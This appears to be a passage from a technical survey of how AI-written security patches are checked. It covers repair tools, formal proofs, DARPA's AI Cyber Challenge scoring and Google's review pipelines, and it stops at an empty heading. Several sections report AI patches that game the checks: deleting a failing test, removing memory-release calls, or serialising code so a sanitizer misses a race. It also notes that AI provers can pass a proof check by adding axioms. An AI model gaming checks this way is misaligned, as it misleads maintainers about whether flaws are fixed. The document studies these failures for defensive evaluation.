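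That theorem would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. The project, lean-zip, therefore also proves facts about the compression format. Its proofs do not cover the C version, so a patch to that version would need its own proof.

### Repair tools that start from a constraint

Several repair tools use this kind of reasoning to construct patches as well as check them. ExtractFix, which Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019) present in *Beyond Tests*, needs only one input that crashes the program. It uses the sanitizer's report to derive a condition that must hold at the crash site to prevent the crash. It then traces this condition back to a place where a fix could go and builds a patch that guarantees the condition holds.

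For example, a loop in the GNU core utilities fills a block of memory by repeatedly doubling a pattern, and a final step copies whatever is still missing. When the block is 13 bytes long, the loop stops too early, so the final copy overlaps its source. ExtractFix derives the constraint that the size must be at most twice the length already filled. It then changes the loop condition from `i < size / 2` to `i <= size / 2`, which is equivalent to the developers' fix. A tool that only had to pass the test could add a special case for `i == 6`, which stops the crash at 13 bytes but not at 7.

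Gao and colleagues tested ExtractFix on 30 vulnerabilities in seven programs. It produced 24 patches, taking nine minutes on average. Sixteen were equivalent to the developers' fixes, and the other eight repaired the vulnerability only partly or behaved differently from those fixes. One cause is that the tool can miss paths through loops when it traces the condition back, which weakens the guarantee.

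Another limit is that the condition covers only the crash. In libtiff, a calculation overflows when an image has 63 or more bits per sample. ExtractFix made the program reject such images, while the developers made it reject any image with more than 16. Both patches remove the overflow, but the tool could not have derived the cutoff of 16 from a condition about overflow.

*Concolic Program Repair* (Shariffdeen, Noller and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool, CPR, that starts with many candidate patches and eliminates those that fail on some input. The paper's example is another libtiff bug, in which the program divides by zero if either of two values, *x* and *y*, is zero. The first crash has *x* = 7 and *y* = 0. A patch that rejects *y* below 1 stops this crash, but the program still crashes when *x* = 0 and *y* = 6. Here, CPR analyzes whole regions of inputs at a time and reduces 69 candidates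 to one, which rejects the image if either value is zero.

On the 30 vulnerabilities from the ExtractFix study, CPR ranked a correct patch first in 7 cases and in the top ten in 20, with an hour for each vulnerability. A simpler method, built for comparison, returned the first patch for which it found no violation, and none of its patches were correct. It often chose a condition that is always true or always false, which made the program stop before the faulty code, like the early return in the `load` example.

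Later work tried to find the condition with less computation. *Program Vulnerability Repair via Inductive Inference* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) infers it from observed program states and reports significantly more repairs than CPR on a set of 39 vulnerabilities. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024) says such methods offer strong guarantees but often scale poorly to large codebases. However, ExtractFix did handle FFmpeg, which has 617,000 lines, because it analyses only a small part of the program.

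These tools can build only simple patches, such as a new or changed condition. A language model can write any kind of patch, which a model checker can then try to verify. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on the model checker of that name, describes a system that accepts a language model's repair only after ESBMC has verified the program again. The guarantee holds only up to a bound, and the tests used C programs with planted defects. Google's CodeMender can also use constraint solvers, and it has annotated existing code so that the compiler can insert bounds checks.

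A model checker may also fail to reach a verdict. *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) reports a "moderately large ratio" of unknown results on neural-network code with planted memory errors, even with five minutes per program. A pipeline that certified patches this way would have to send those cases to a person or leave them unfixed.

### Cheap proofs and the cost of a specification

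Formal checks offer a good argument for doing without a human reviewer. A machine checks the proof and rejects any faulty step, however convincing it looks, so nobody has to read the proof. A language model used as a judge gives no such assurance. For memory errors, the property to prove is the same in every program, so nobody has to write it for each project. A project that writes a full specification can reuse it for every later patch to the same code, whereas a reviewer has to read each patch.

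Proofs also take much less time and effort than they used to. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes HACL*, a cryptographic library that researchers and PhD students wrote and verified over many years. Its 245,000 lines of verified source generate 135,000 lines of usable code. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that building lean-zip took about two months in 2026 and some 660 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic has since completed a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

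Even an easily produced proof needs a formal specification, and most deployed C and Java code has none. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that functions often depend on conditions that only their callers enforce. In its system, BMC-Agent, language models propose a contract for each function, stating what it requires and guarantees. A model checker then checks the function against the contract.

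One example is a function that reads four bytes from an address without checking that four bytes are there. The model first proposes the requirement that the address not be null. The checker finds a valid address with fewer than four readable bytes after it, so the model strengthens the requirement, and the proof then succeeds. The program's own callers meet this requirement. An outside program that calls the function with a shorter block can still trigger the bad read, and whether that is a vulnerability depends on what the developers promised to outside users.

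Sun and colleagues warn that a contract inferred only from a function's code can define an error as intended behaviour. BMC-Agent therefore also analyses how callers use the function. It treats a success as inconclusive if the checker had no conditions to test. This rule could still miss a patch that disables one feature, since the checker may have conditions to test in the rest of the program.

AI-written specifications have other faults. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a Lean benchmark for verified code, lists 80 entries with faulty reference specifications. One accepts an empty output because its requirement applies only under a condition that an empty output never meets. *FVSpec* (2026) warns that an AI system can pass the kernel's check by changing the problem, for example by adding an axiom. A pipeline therefore has to check both that the proof is valid and that the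 system proved the original statement.

AI can miss errors even when it checks repeatedly. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project in mathematics rather than software, three wrong statements passed several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. The project recommends that people review every statement before the AI tries to prove it.

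Reviewing a specification could still save a lot of work, because it is often shorter and simpler than the program. The maintainers of a compression library that already has one could rely on it to accept many patches. But for a backlog spread over hundreds of C projects, someone would first have to write and approve a specification for each affected component. Many of the questions they would have to answer are ones a patch reviewer already faces, such as whether an over-long colour table should cause an error.

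### Defects around verified software

The kernel itself can accept a false proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say they released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Independent checkers offer some protection, but Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that one of them, Nanoda, also accepted the false proof. Trail of Bits later found a Lean bug that let a very short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass as checked.

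Bugs in a proof checker matter more when an AI system writes the proofs, because a system that tries many ways to get a proof accepted may find one that exploits such a bug. But most known defects in verified software have had other causes.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three formally verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. In one case, a server crashed because its code treated a single read from the network as a whole request when only part had arrived. Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those bugs could cause the tools to approve incorrect programs. The remaining two were in specifications. The researchers spent more than eight months looking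 for bugs in the verified protocols themselves and found none, although mature unverified systems have many.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries promoted as verified. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in a decompression step. A patch that met that specification would have reproduced the error.

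*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports the strongest test of AI-written proofs so far, an attack on lean-zip. The tester removed the proofs and documentation from the code, so that they would not discourage the attacker, and had a Claude agent try to break it. In more than 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find a buffer overflow in the runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. It also found that a small archive could crash lean-zip if the archive's stated file size was enormous. The part of lean-zip that reads archives had no proofs, and it used the stated size without checking it against the actual one, much as OpenSSL had done with heartbeats.

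## How DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge scored patches

For the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, DARPA had to combine several kinds of check in one pipeline that could grade patches at scale. Seven cyber reasoning systems ran for about 143 hours. They searched real open-source C and Java programs for vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had planted, and submitted proofs and patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 63 planted vulnerabilities in 48 scored challenges in *SoK*. Most were new bugs modelled on old ones, because the fix for a well-known bug might have been in a language model's training data. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

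### Testing a patch against every team's proofs

In the semifinal, held in August 2024, a system could submit a patch only for a vulnerability it had already proved, and had to specify which one. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), a patch scored 1 if the patched program passed all the functional tests and no longer triggered a sanitizer, and 0 otherwise. The organisers knew that tools which generate and test patches tend to overfit, so they kept some tests secret and planned to run additional analysis tools. They did not measure whether a patch introduced new vulnerabilities. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15 of them.

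This method gave no credit to a system that was good at patching but poor at finding bugs. It was also a narrow test, since DARPA later described it as scoring each patch against a single proof. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) changed both rules. A team could now submit a patch without any proof of its own, and the organisers tested it in four steps:

1. They applied the patch to the source code.
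2. They built the program and the harness.
3. They ran all the functional tests, which could include both the project's public tests and new ones that the organisers had written.
4. After the deadline, they ran the proofs of vulnerability from all seven teams, along with their own.

To get credit for fixing a vulnerability, a patch had to stop every proof in the pool for that vulnerability. In DARPA's example, the pool holds five proofs: one from team A, two from team B, one from team D and one from the organisers. If team A's patch stops team A's own proof but misses one of team B's, the patch earns no credit.

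The patch writer had not seen most of the proofs in the pool, so it could not fit the patch to them. The teams also had a reason to supply difficult variants, because a duplicate proof did not count against its sender but could expose a rival's incomplete patch. *AIxCC finals*, by second-place Trail of Bits, describes submitting proofs that might break other teams' patches. A project with a single patching system has no such rivals, although it could run several systems and pool their proofs.

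The strength of the test varied by vulnerability. Another vulnerability in DARPA's example has only one proof, so a patch for it undergoes no more testing than it would have in the semifinal. Having many proofs doesn't guarantee variety either. The Lacrosse system generated over 1,200 proofs for a single vulnerability before it ran out of resources and crashed, and many of them may have taken the same path through the code.

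The organisers also had to match each proof to a vulnerability. Among other methods, they compared the crashes and checked which proofs their own patches stopped. A mistake, such as putting a proof of a neighbouring bug in the wrong pool, could unfairly penalise a good patch. The sorting was sometimes hard. The network tool shadowsocks, for example, had five planted overflows in one long function. They differed only in their line numbers, and several teams' systems failed to tell them apart.

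DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the program through a harness, so every variant tested only for a crash, and the functional tests had to check everything else.

### Patches that hide a fault

Some bad patches could pass all four steps. For example, a "double free" is an error in which a program releases the same block of memory twice, which can let an attacker corrupt the program's data. A patch that deleted every instruction that releases memory would stop all the proofs from working. The program would then use more and more memory, but a short functional test would probably finish before this caused any trouble.

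DARPA gave this example under the heading "No Superman Defenses", a rule against "unrealistic patches that hide an issue". Other rules prohibited patches that kept a sanitizer from detecting the error, for instance by moving the vulnerable code to a separate process. Patches also could not change the harness or the functional tests. A script can check which files a patch changes, but deciding whether a patch is realistic takes judgement.

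DARPA's guide therefore provides for both automated and human review after the round, including a review of each patch's quality and integrity. *PatchIsland*, which describes part of Team Atlanta's winning system, reports that the organisers validated the submitted patches by hand. The published results record whether a patch counted, but not whether a rejected patch failed on a variant or in human review, so they can't show how well the automatic steps would have worked alone.

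The score also left out some things that matter to maintainers, such as speed. In *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*, Trail of Bits warned that under the draft rules a patch could be correct but too slow to use, and asked DARPA to score speed and memory use. For the final, DARPA considered honouring patches that barely slowed the program, but the honour carried no points.

### The price of a wrong patch

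A patch was worth up to 6 points, and a proof of vulnerability up to 2. DARPA (2025) chose this ratio to favour patching over finding bugs. Both values fell steadily over the challenge to half of their starting level at the deadline. Teams had 12 hours to search a whole program or 6 hours to examine a recent change to one. The value of a patch was

6 × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)).

A team could also submit a "bundle", which stated that a particular patch fixed the vulnerability shown by a particular proof. A correct bundle earned half the combined value of the two, and an incorrect one lost points. Finally, the organisers multiplied the team's total for the challenge by an accuracy multiplier,

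1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. (Teams could also earn points for judging reports from bug-scanning tools, which the examples below leave out.)

Suppose a team submits a proof as soon as the challenge opens and earns 2 points. Halfway through, it submits a correct patch worth 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. A bundle linking the two adds half of their combined 6.5 points, or 3.25, for a total of 9.75. If the team also submits one wrong patch, three of its four submissions are accurate, so *r* is 0.75. The multiplier is then 1 − 0.25⁴, or about 0.996, which lowers the team's score by about 0.04 points.

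The penalty grows quickly as wrong patches accumulate:

| Wrong patches alongside the three accurate submissions | Accuracy multiplier | Final score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 9.71 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 9.14 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.684 | 6.67 | 3.08 |

In a 12-hour challenge, a correct patch and its bundle together lost about 0.375 points for each hour of delay, so a six-minute delay lost a team about as many points as one wrong patch. In a 6-hour challenge, a three-minute delay had the same effect. Five minutes of fuzzing before each submission could still raise a team's score if it showed that the team's only patch was bad and left time to write a better one, but avoiding the accuracy penalty was a weak reason to fuzz.

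The formula also rewarded guessing. Suppose the same team has made no wrong submissions, and just before the deadline it has an untested idea for patching another vulnerability in the same program. A correct patch would add at least 3 points and a wrong one would subtract 0.04, so the guess is worth submitting if it has more than about a 1 in 80 chance of being right. Trail of Bits reports that Theori, which came third, allowed itself up to two speculative patches for each one based on a proof. For a team with a correct proof, patch and bundle, two wrong guesses would reduce the score by only 2.6%.

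A maintainer who receives a working proof and a correct patch might gladly put up with one bad patch as well, and so might also set the penalty this low. The organisers tried to take this view. Zhang and colleagues explain that they based the points on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. They also wanted the multiplier to tolerate a reasonable number of errors so that teams could experiment.

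But a maintainer first has to find out which patch is wrong. The competition's organisers did this by using a pool of secret proofs and, where necessary, reading the patches. A maintainer with only the project's tests might need hours to find a subtle mistake. One wrong patch reduced the team's score for that challenge by 1/256. If the correct submissions saved a maintainer 20 hours, that penalty would be fair only if the wrong one wasted no more than about five minutes.

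The multiplier also applied to each challenge separately. A system that sent 40 wrong patches to one project could lose most of its points there but none elsewhere, and that project's maintainer would still have had to read all 40.

The bundle penalty was stricter. If a team submits only an immediate proof and a patch that fails to stop it, and bundles the two, it loses 1 of the proof's 2 points for the incorrect bundle. Only one of the three submissions is accurate, so the multiplier falls to about 0.80 and the team keeps 0.80 points, compared with 2 if it had submitted just the proof. A wrong patch loses the team many more points when bundled because the team has also claimed that the patch works. A pipeline makes the same claim whenever it certifies a patch.

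Both penalties applied only to errors that the organisers found, so a wrong patch that passed every test and the later review earned up to 6 points, the same as a correct one. The formula could therefore discourage careless submissions but could not penalise undetected errors, which matter most when no person reads the patch.

### What counted as inaccurate

The rules for *r* also affect how to interpret the teams' results. A patch counted as inaccurate if it failed to apply, failed to build, or fixed no known vulnerability. A correct patch for a real bug could therefore count as inaccurate if nobody had submitted a proof of that bug.

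A working patch could also count as inaccurate. When a team's patches overlapped, the organisers selected the smallest set that fixed the most vulnerabilities, preferring the latest version and patches aimed at a specific bug, and counted the rest as inaccurate. A team that submitted two correct patches for the same overflow therefore got one accurate submission and one inaccurate one.

In contrast, a patch that applied and built but failed the functional tests did not affect accuracy. DARPA reasoned that developers normally revise a patch after seeing test results, and that some systems might not have been able to run the tests. The rule is sensible for a competition, but it meant that a patch earned no points and was not penalized if it stopped a crash by breaking a feature.

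The resulting accuracy rate differs from the share of patches that a careful reviewer would approve, because it counts some correct patches as failures and leaves out some clearly bad ones.

### Results by team

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, or 68% of the total. DARPA first gave the total as 70, so some accounts put the share patched at 61%. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the widely quoted $152 as the cost of a successful task of any kind, including proofs and bundles as well as patches.

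The total of 43 covers all the systems combined. The best single system, Team Atlanta's, had 31 accepted patches. The table gives each team's results and the checks it ran on its own patches before submitting them. This information comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of the competition database and the teams' code. In addition to the checks in the table, all the systems built the patched program, and all but 42-b3yond-6ug ran the project's tests when they could.

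| Team | Final score | Patches accepted, of those counted | Proofs rerun before submission | Language model as judge | Fuzzing of the patched program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 of 37 (83.8%) | All it had | Yes | No |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 of 24 (79.2%) | Up to 15 per sanitizer | No | No |
| Theori | 210.7 | 20 of 63 (31.7%) | All it had | No | No |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | Up to 5 | Only for patches without a proof | 25 seconds, only for patches without a proof |
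| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 of 11 (100%) | Up to 20 per vulnerability | Yes | 5 minutes |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 of 4 (75.0%) | All it had | No | No |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 (33.3%) | One | No | No |

The final scores are a weak measure of patch quality because reliability had a large effect on them. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped working partway through the competition, and a bug kept 42-b3yond-6ug from submitting most of its patches. Team Atlanta gained much of its lead after close competitors' systems had stopped.

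The accuracy penalty decided second place. Before the penalty, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points, partly for inaccurate proofs, and fell to third, which reduced its prize from $3 million to $1.5 million. Fuzzing Brain lost 13.5 points but would have come fourth without the penalty too. Theori and Fuzzing Brain together submitted 89 of the 103 patches counted as inaccurate.

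Many of the 89 may have been duplicates of patches that worked. Sheng and colleagues let their system, Fuzzing Brain, submit up to five patches for each vulnerability. If all five were correct, the organisers would normally select one and count the other four as inaccurate, giving an accuracy of 20%. The team's actual accuracy was 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that both teams' failures came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because their systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. The low percentages therefore reflect the teams' submission strategies at least as much as the quality of their patches.

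For the same reason, the table doesn't show which checks work best. Theori had low accuracy even though it reran every proof it had, while Trail of Bits did well without a judge or fuzzing. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems tended to test against several proofs, fuzz their patches or have a language model reflect on failed attempts. But the systems also differed in their models, the bugs they found and how readily they submitted patches.

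Shellphish's perfect record covers only 11 patches. A system whose patches were accepted 80% of the time would get 11 out of 11 about one time in twelve. Zhang and colleagues credit the result to strict filtering and to the particular challenges that Shellphish patched, and they don't conclude that it had solved the problem of wrong patches. Strict filtering may also have reduced the number of patches Shellphish had accepted, since four teams had more. But Shellphish also had configuration problems, so the filter may not be the cause.

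Fuzzing Brain's short fuzzing run was a much weaker check, because the team used it only for patches written without a proof. Sheng and colleagues describe a 60-second run, while Zhang and colleagues found 25 seconds in the submitted code. The system tried such patches only after half the challenge had passed without a proof, and by then its fuzzers had run for at least three hours without crashing the unpatched program. Another minute or less of fuzzing could reveal serious new damage, but a run without a crash was almost no evidence that the patch had fixed anything, since a patch that changed nothing would probably have passed too.

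Team Atlanta's results show how often patches can fail after a careful system approves them. Its paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), reports plausible patches for 42 vulnerabilities and correct patches for 31 of them. For the other 11, roughly a quarter, the patch passed the system's checks but earned no credit. Some of these patches may have failed functional tests that the system couldn't run. Such failures do not affect the team's accuracy of 83.8%, which may therefore overstate its performance.

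The planted bugs limit how far these results apply to an ordinary backlog. Some were textbook errors that needed only a bounds check. A few were artificial back doors, marked with the word "flag", that a patch only had to delete. The systems also found real, unplanted bugs. DARPA counted 18 of these bugs and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 bugs and 12 patches. By DARPA's count, all 11 patches were for Java programs, and three came without a proof. The organisers had no planted flaw to compare with the real bugs, so the tests depended more heavily on what the teams had found.

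### Patches that passed the tests but failed review

Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler patching agents on the 63 planted vulnerabilities and had people check the results. The group includes members of competing teams and of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the competition. This gave them unusually good access to the data, but also a stake in the competition's reputation. The results below are for these two agents, one of which came from Team Atlanta's system, and not for the teams' complete systems.

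One agent, MultiRetrieval, searches the code, writes a patch, tests it and tries again. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and received the proofs of vulnerability and sanitizer reports, so they didn't have to find the bugs. Each agent ran three times per vulnerability. The researchers built each patched program, reran the proof and ran the functional tests. Two reviewers then independently examined the patches that passed.

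| Agent | Passed all automatic checks | Rejected in manual review | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 | 37.7% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 | 45.6% |

These seem to be counts of vulnerabilities rather than individual patches. Claude Code produced a valid patch for 33 vulnerabilities, which plus its 20 rejections makes exactly 53. For MultiRetrieval, 31 vulnerabilities with a valid patch plus 26 rejections makes 57. If a vulnerability counted as patched when any of the three runs succeeded, the false discovery rate for individual patches could be higher than the table suggests.

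The rates are close to the 48% found in PVBench, which used different bugs and different 2025 models. But they don't measure the complete test used in the final. Zhang and colleagues mention rerunning the proof, but they don't mention running the variants from all seven teams, which might have exposed some of the rejected patches.

The reviewers found five kinds of error:

- Some patches missed the root cause. PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, had a loop that certain files could keep running forever. Instead of correcting the loop, a patch stopped it after a fixed number of rounds. The program no longer hangs, but the fault that kept the loop going is still there.
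- Others were incomplete. An XML file can ask the program reading it to fetch other files or web addresses, which an attacker can use to reach private data. A patch for PDFBox tightened the settings that control this but left out a critical one. A variant that used the remaining opening could have caught the mistake.
- Some changed what the program does. The image library libavif converts colours using the values of neighbouring pixels. A patch stopped the crash but handled those neighbours wrongly, so colours at the edges came out wrong. The functional tests didn't cover this.
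- Some introduced new bugs. In systemd, which manages services on Linux computers, a patch for a double free removed an instruction that releases memory. The program then failed to release memory it no longer needed. This is a small version of the "Superman" defence that DARPA had prohibited.
- Others showed a lack of specialist knowledge. Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, handles both the length that a packet states for itself and lengths that the program has verified. Patches for one vulnerability confused the two and, as in Heartbleed, relied on a number that an attacker can choose.

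Zhang and colleagues don't say how common each kind of error was, but they give examples from ten vulnerabilities where the patch changed the program's behaviour, six where it missed the cause, and six where the fix was incomplete. If these examples are typical, many of the errors would go undetected even with a larger pool of variants.

The competition systems patched 16 vulnerabilities for which neither simple agent had produced a valid patch, including several where the agents' patches were incomplete or changed the program's behaviour. The additional checks may have helped, but so may stronger models. Fuzzing Brain, for example, also used Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3.

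The language models for both agents cost $341 in total, while the manual review took two person-weeks. If the 110 results in the table made up most of that work, each took about 45 minutes of the two reviewers' combined time. At that pace, reviewing one patch for each of the 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed by May 2026 would take about 29 person-weeks. That work would be spread over hundreds of projects, so it is manageable unless much of it falls to a few maintainers.

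## Google's patching pipelines and their human reviewers

Google's engineers review AI-written patches as part of their normal work, before the code goes into use, whereas in DARPA's competition people reviewed the patches after the round had ended. *AI-powered patching* (Nowakowski and Keller, 2024) describes an early pipeline that fixed sanitizer bugs in Google's own code. According to the paper, the technology of the time still required people to review every AI-written fix, even one that passed all the tests.

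### Two rounds of review in 2024

Google runs sanitizer tests on its C, C++, Java and Go projects during off-peak hours. The tests cover code that engineers have already merged, so the bugs don't hold up anyone's work and tend to take longer to get fixed.

The pipeline needs a test that reliably reproduces the bug, partly to confirm that nobody has already fixed it. It then chooses a file to change, which may not be the file where the program crashed. Asking a language model to choose worked poorly, so Google trained a small model on thousands of past bugs to score the files. The pipeline gives the most likely file and the error to a language model, which writes a fix. It then turns the fix into a commit (a recorded change to the code), runs automated tests and repeats the sanitizer check. Each model gets a few attempts before the pipeline tries another.

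The best model, a version of Gemini trained on several thousand earlier sanitizer fixes, fixed 15% of the bugs. Google's first models fixed about 5%. The 15% is a share of bugs, so it doesn't show how many of the patches were correct. Nowakowski and Keller don't say whether they counted fixes before or after human review.

Their review figures are more useful for judging the tests. In the first round, engineers rejected about 10% to 20% of the commits that had passed the tests, because they didn't fix the problem or made the code worse. The rest went to the code owners, the engineers responsible for the affected code, who accepted about 95% without discussion.

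About 76% to 86% of the commits that passed the tests got through both rounds of review without discussion. If all the others were wrong and the reviewers missed nothing, the tests had a false discovery rate of 14% to 24%. This is far below the 48% in PVBench, although PVBench used newer models. One likely reason is that Google's pipeline produced patches mainly for easy bugs. It did best on uses of uninitialised values, where the fix is often to set a starting value.

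The reviewers may also have missed errors. The code owners accepted these commits more readily than commits by their colleagues. Nowakowski and Keller suggest that the first round had already removed the bad patches, but also that the owners may have trusted the patches more because a machine wrote them. They recommend warning developers about the mistakes language models make. They do not report how many accepted patches later proved faulty, a number that would help distinguish between the two explanations.

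Some of the suggestions show how a bad patch can pass automatic checks. One removed the failing test instead of fixing the code. Another dealt with a data race, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and the result depends on their timing. This patch made the code run one step at a time and added a comment that it "cannot run in parallel because it causes a data race". The sanitizer then finds no race, but the program may be much slower. A script could catch the deleted test by checking which files a patch changes, but whether the slowdown is acceptable depends on what the code is for.

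Google had accepted several hundred of these commits by January 2024, each of which would have taken an engineer an average of two hours to write. Nowakowski and Keller don't report how long the reviewers spent, but a rough estimate is possible of how much review would cancel the saving. For every 100 commits that pass the tests, 80 to 90 reach the code owners, which saves 160 to 180 hours of writing if all of them are good. The code owners would have had to review a colleague's fix anyway, so only the first-round reviewers' time is extra. They would have to spend more than an hour and a half on each of the 100 commits before Google lost time. As a filter, the pipeline almost certainly saved Google time, even though it fixed only 15% of the bugs.

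### Passing the tests and matching the real fix

The engineers in the 2024 pipeline reviewed patches for open bugs, so they had no known fix to compare them with. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead used GITS-Eval, a set of 178 bugs that Google's engineers had already fixed. People had reported 78 of them. Of the 100 reported by machines, 50 came from sanitizers and 50 from a tool that finds tests whose results depend on the order they run in.

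Their agent, Passerine, used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and made 20 attempts at each bug. One researcher then compared the patches that passed the tests with the engineers' fixes, consulting two others in difficult cases.

| Type of bug | Bugs | At least one patch passed the tests | At least one patch was equivalent to the real fix | Bugs with a passing patch but no equivalent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
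| Reported by people | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% | 6 of 20 |
| Reported by machines | 100 | 73% | 43% | 30 of 73 |
| – from sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% | 8 of 39 |
| – from the test-order tool | 50 | 68% | 24% | 22 of 34 |

The gap is widest for the test-order bugs because the check on their patches was weak. In such a bug, one test may need a file that another test creates, so the tests fail if they run in the wrong order. The bug report gives a single failing order, and the researchers reran only that one. A patch could work for that order and fail for others. Rondon and colleagues think trying more orders would have removed more wrong patches.

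For human-reported bugs, the researchers checked Passerine's patches with the tests that came with the engineers' own fixes, which Passerine had not seen. An ordinary pipeline has no such tests, so the narrower gap for these bugs is not evidence that it would do as well.

The table also makes the agent look more reliable than a reviewer would find it. A bug counts as a success if one of 20 attempts was right, even if several others passed the tests but were wrong. Someone would still have to pick the right patch from those that passed.

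Google later examined individual patches from a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, three researchers assessed each of 115 patches that had passed the test for a sanitizer bug. After discussing their disagreements, they judged 71 of the patches (62%) invalid.

This is several times the 2024 rejection rate, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The newer agent found a passing patch for 48 of its 50 bugs, so it patched many that the old pipeline would have left unpatched. The researchers also sampled up to three different patches per bug, which gives unusual patches more weight. They had the real fix and a written list of requirements, so they could notice faults that the 2024 engineers might have missed.

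A patch judged "invalid" may still close the security hole, for example if it was rejected for managing memory in a way Google discourages. When the study's model judge applied the same kind of list to 504 patches that had passed the tests, it rejected 219. About 61% of those rejections were for breaking a listed requirement, often one about design or coding style, and 27% were for missing the root cause.

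The same study found that reviewers working alone often disagree. Three of the researchers judged 52 patches for five bugs, each using their own list of requirements. All three had the bug report and the real fix. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed about the root cause and about whether to accept unnecessary changes, and sometimes they misunderstood the code. Three new reviewers who shared one list for each bug reached 0.66.

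The reviewers were experienced engineers but had not written the code, and its owners might agree with each other more often. Still, a pipeline that rejects a tenth of the patches a reviewer would approve may be no less consistent than a second reviewer. Automated validation should be compared with what human reviewers actually do, and they often disagree.

### Showing reviewers fewer bad patches

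Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstain and Validate* that patches with little chance of acceptance waste the time of the developers who review them and make developers trust automated changes less. They therefore added two filters to Google's repair agent. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and skips bugs that the agent will probably fail to fix. After the agent's patch passes the ordinary tests, another model drafts a list of what a fix should do, without seeing the real fix, and judges the patch against it.

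The researchers tested both filters on 174 human-reported bugs. A patch counted as successful if it passed the test from the engineers' fix.

| Filters in use | Bugs remaining | Chance that a single attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Skip unpromising bugs | 39 | 21% |
| Also require the model's approval of the patch | 33 | 29% |
| Show only the top quarter of patches by the model's confidence | 25 | 35% |
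| Show only the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

At the strictest setting, about half the patches a reviewer sees are good, instead of one in nine, but the reviewer sees patches for only 12 of the 174 bugs. If the agent wrote one good patch for a bug, the strictest filter would show it to the reviewer only 16% of the time, and the most lenient only 54%. The program's users stay exposed to every bug whose good patch the filter discards.

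For sanitizer bugs, which are closer to the vulnerabilities discussed here, the filter helped much less. In a set of 50 bugs, about half of the patches that passed the reproduction test were correct, averaged across the bugs. The strictest filter raised this to 62%, or to 65% in a version without the list of requirements. A reviewer who instead read four of the passing patches at random had a 74% chance of seeing a correct one. For data races, the filter was slightly worse than the reproduction test alone. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a patch can stop a race by making parts of the program wait for each other, and that such a patch can pass the model's check even though a Google developer would not accept it.

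In one of the filter's mistakes, the bug report called for a different number format in only one situation, but the agent's patch changed the format everywhere. The judging model approved the patch because its list of requirements also left out that restriction.

Google also ran the system live on 198 Java bugs in which programs tried to use objects that didn't exist. The pipeline filtered the patches and chose one for each bug by majority vote among up to five attempts. A patch entered Google's codebase only if a code owner accepted it. Of the patches that passed the build and regression tests, 38% were acceptable. The strictest filter would have raised this to 62%, so without code owners, more than a third of the released patches would still have been unacceptable.

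### CodeMender's checks and its 72 fixes

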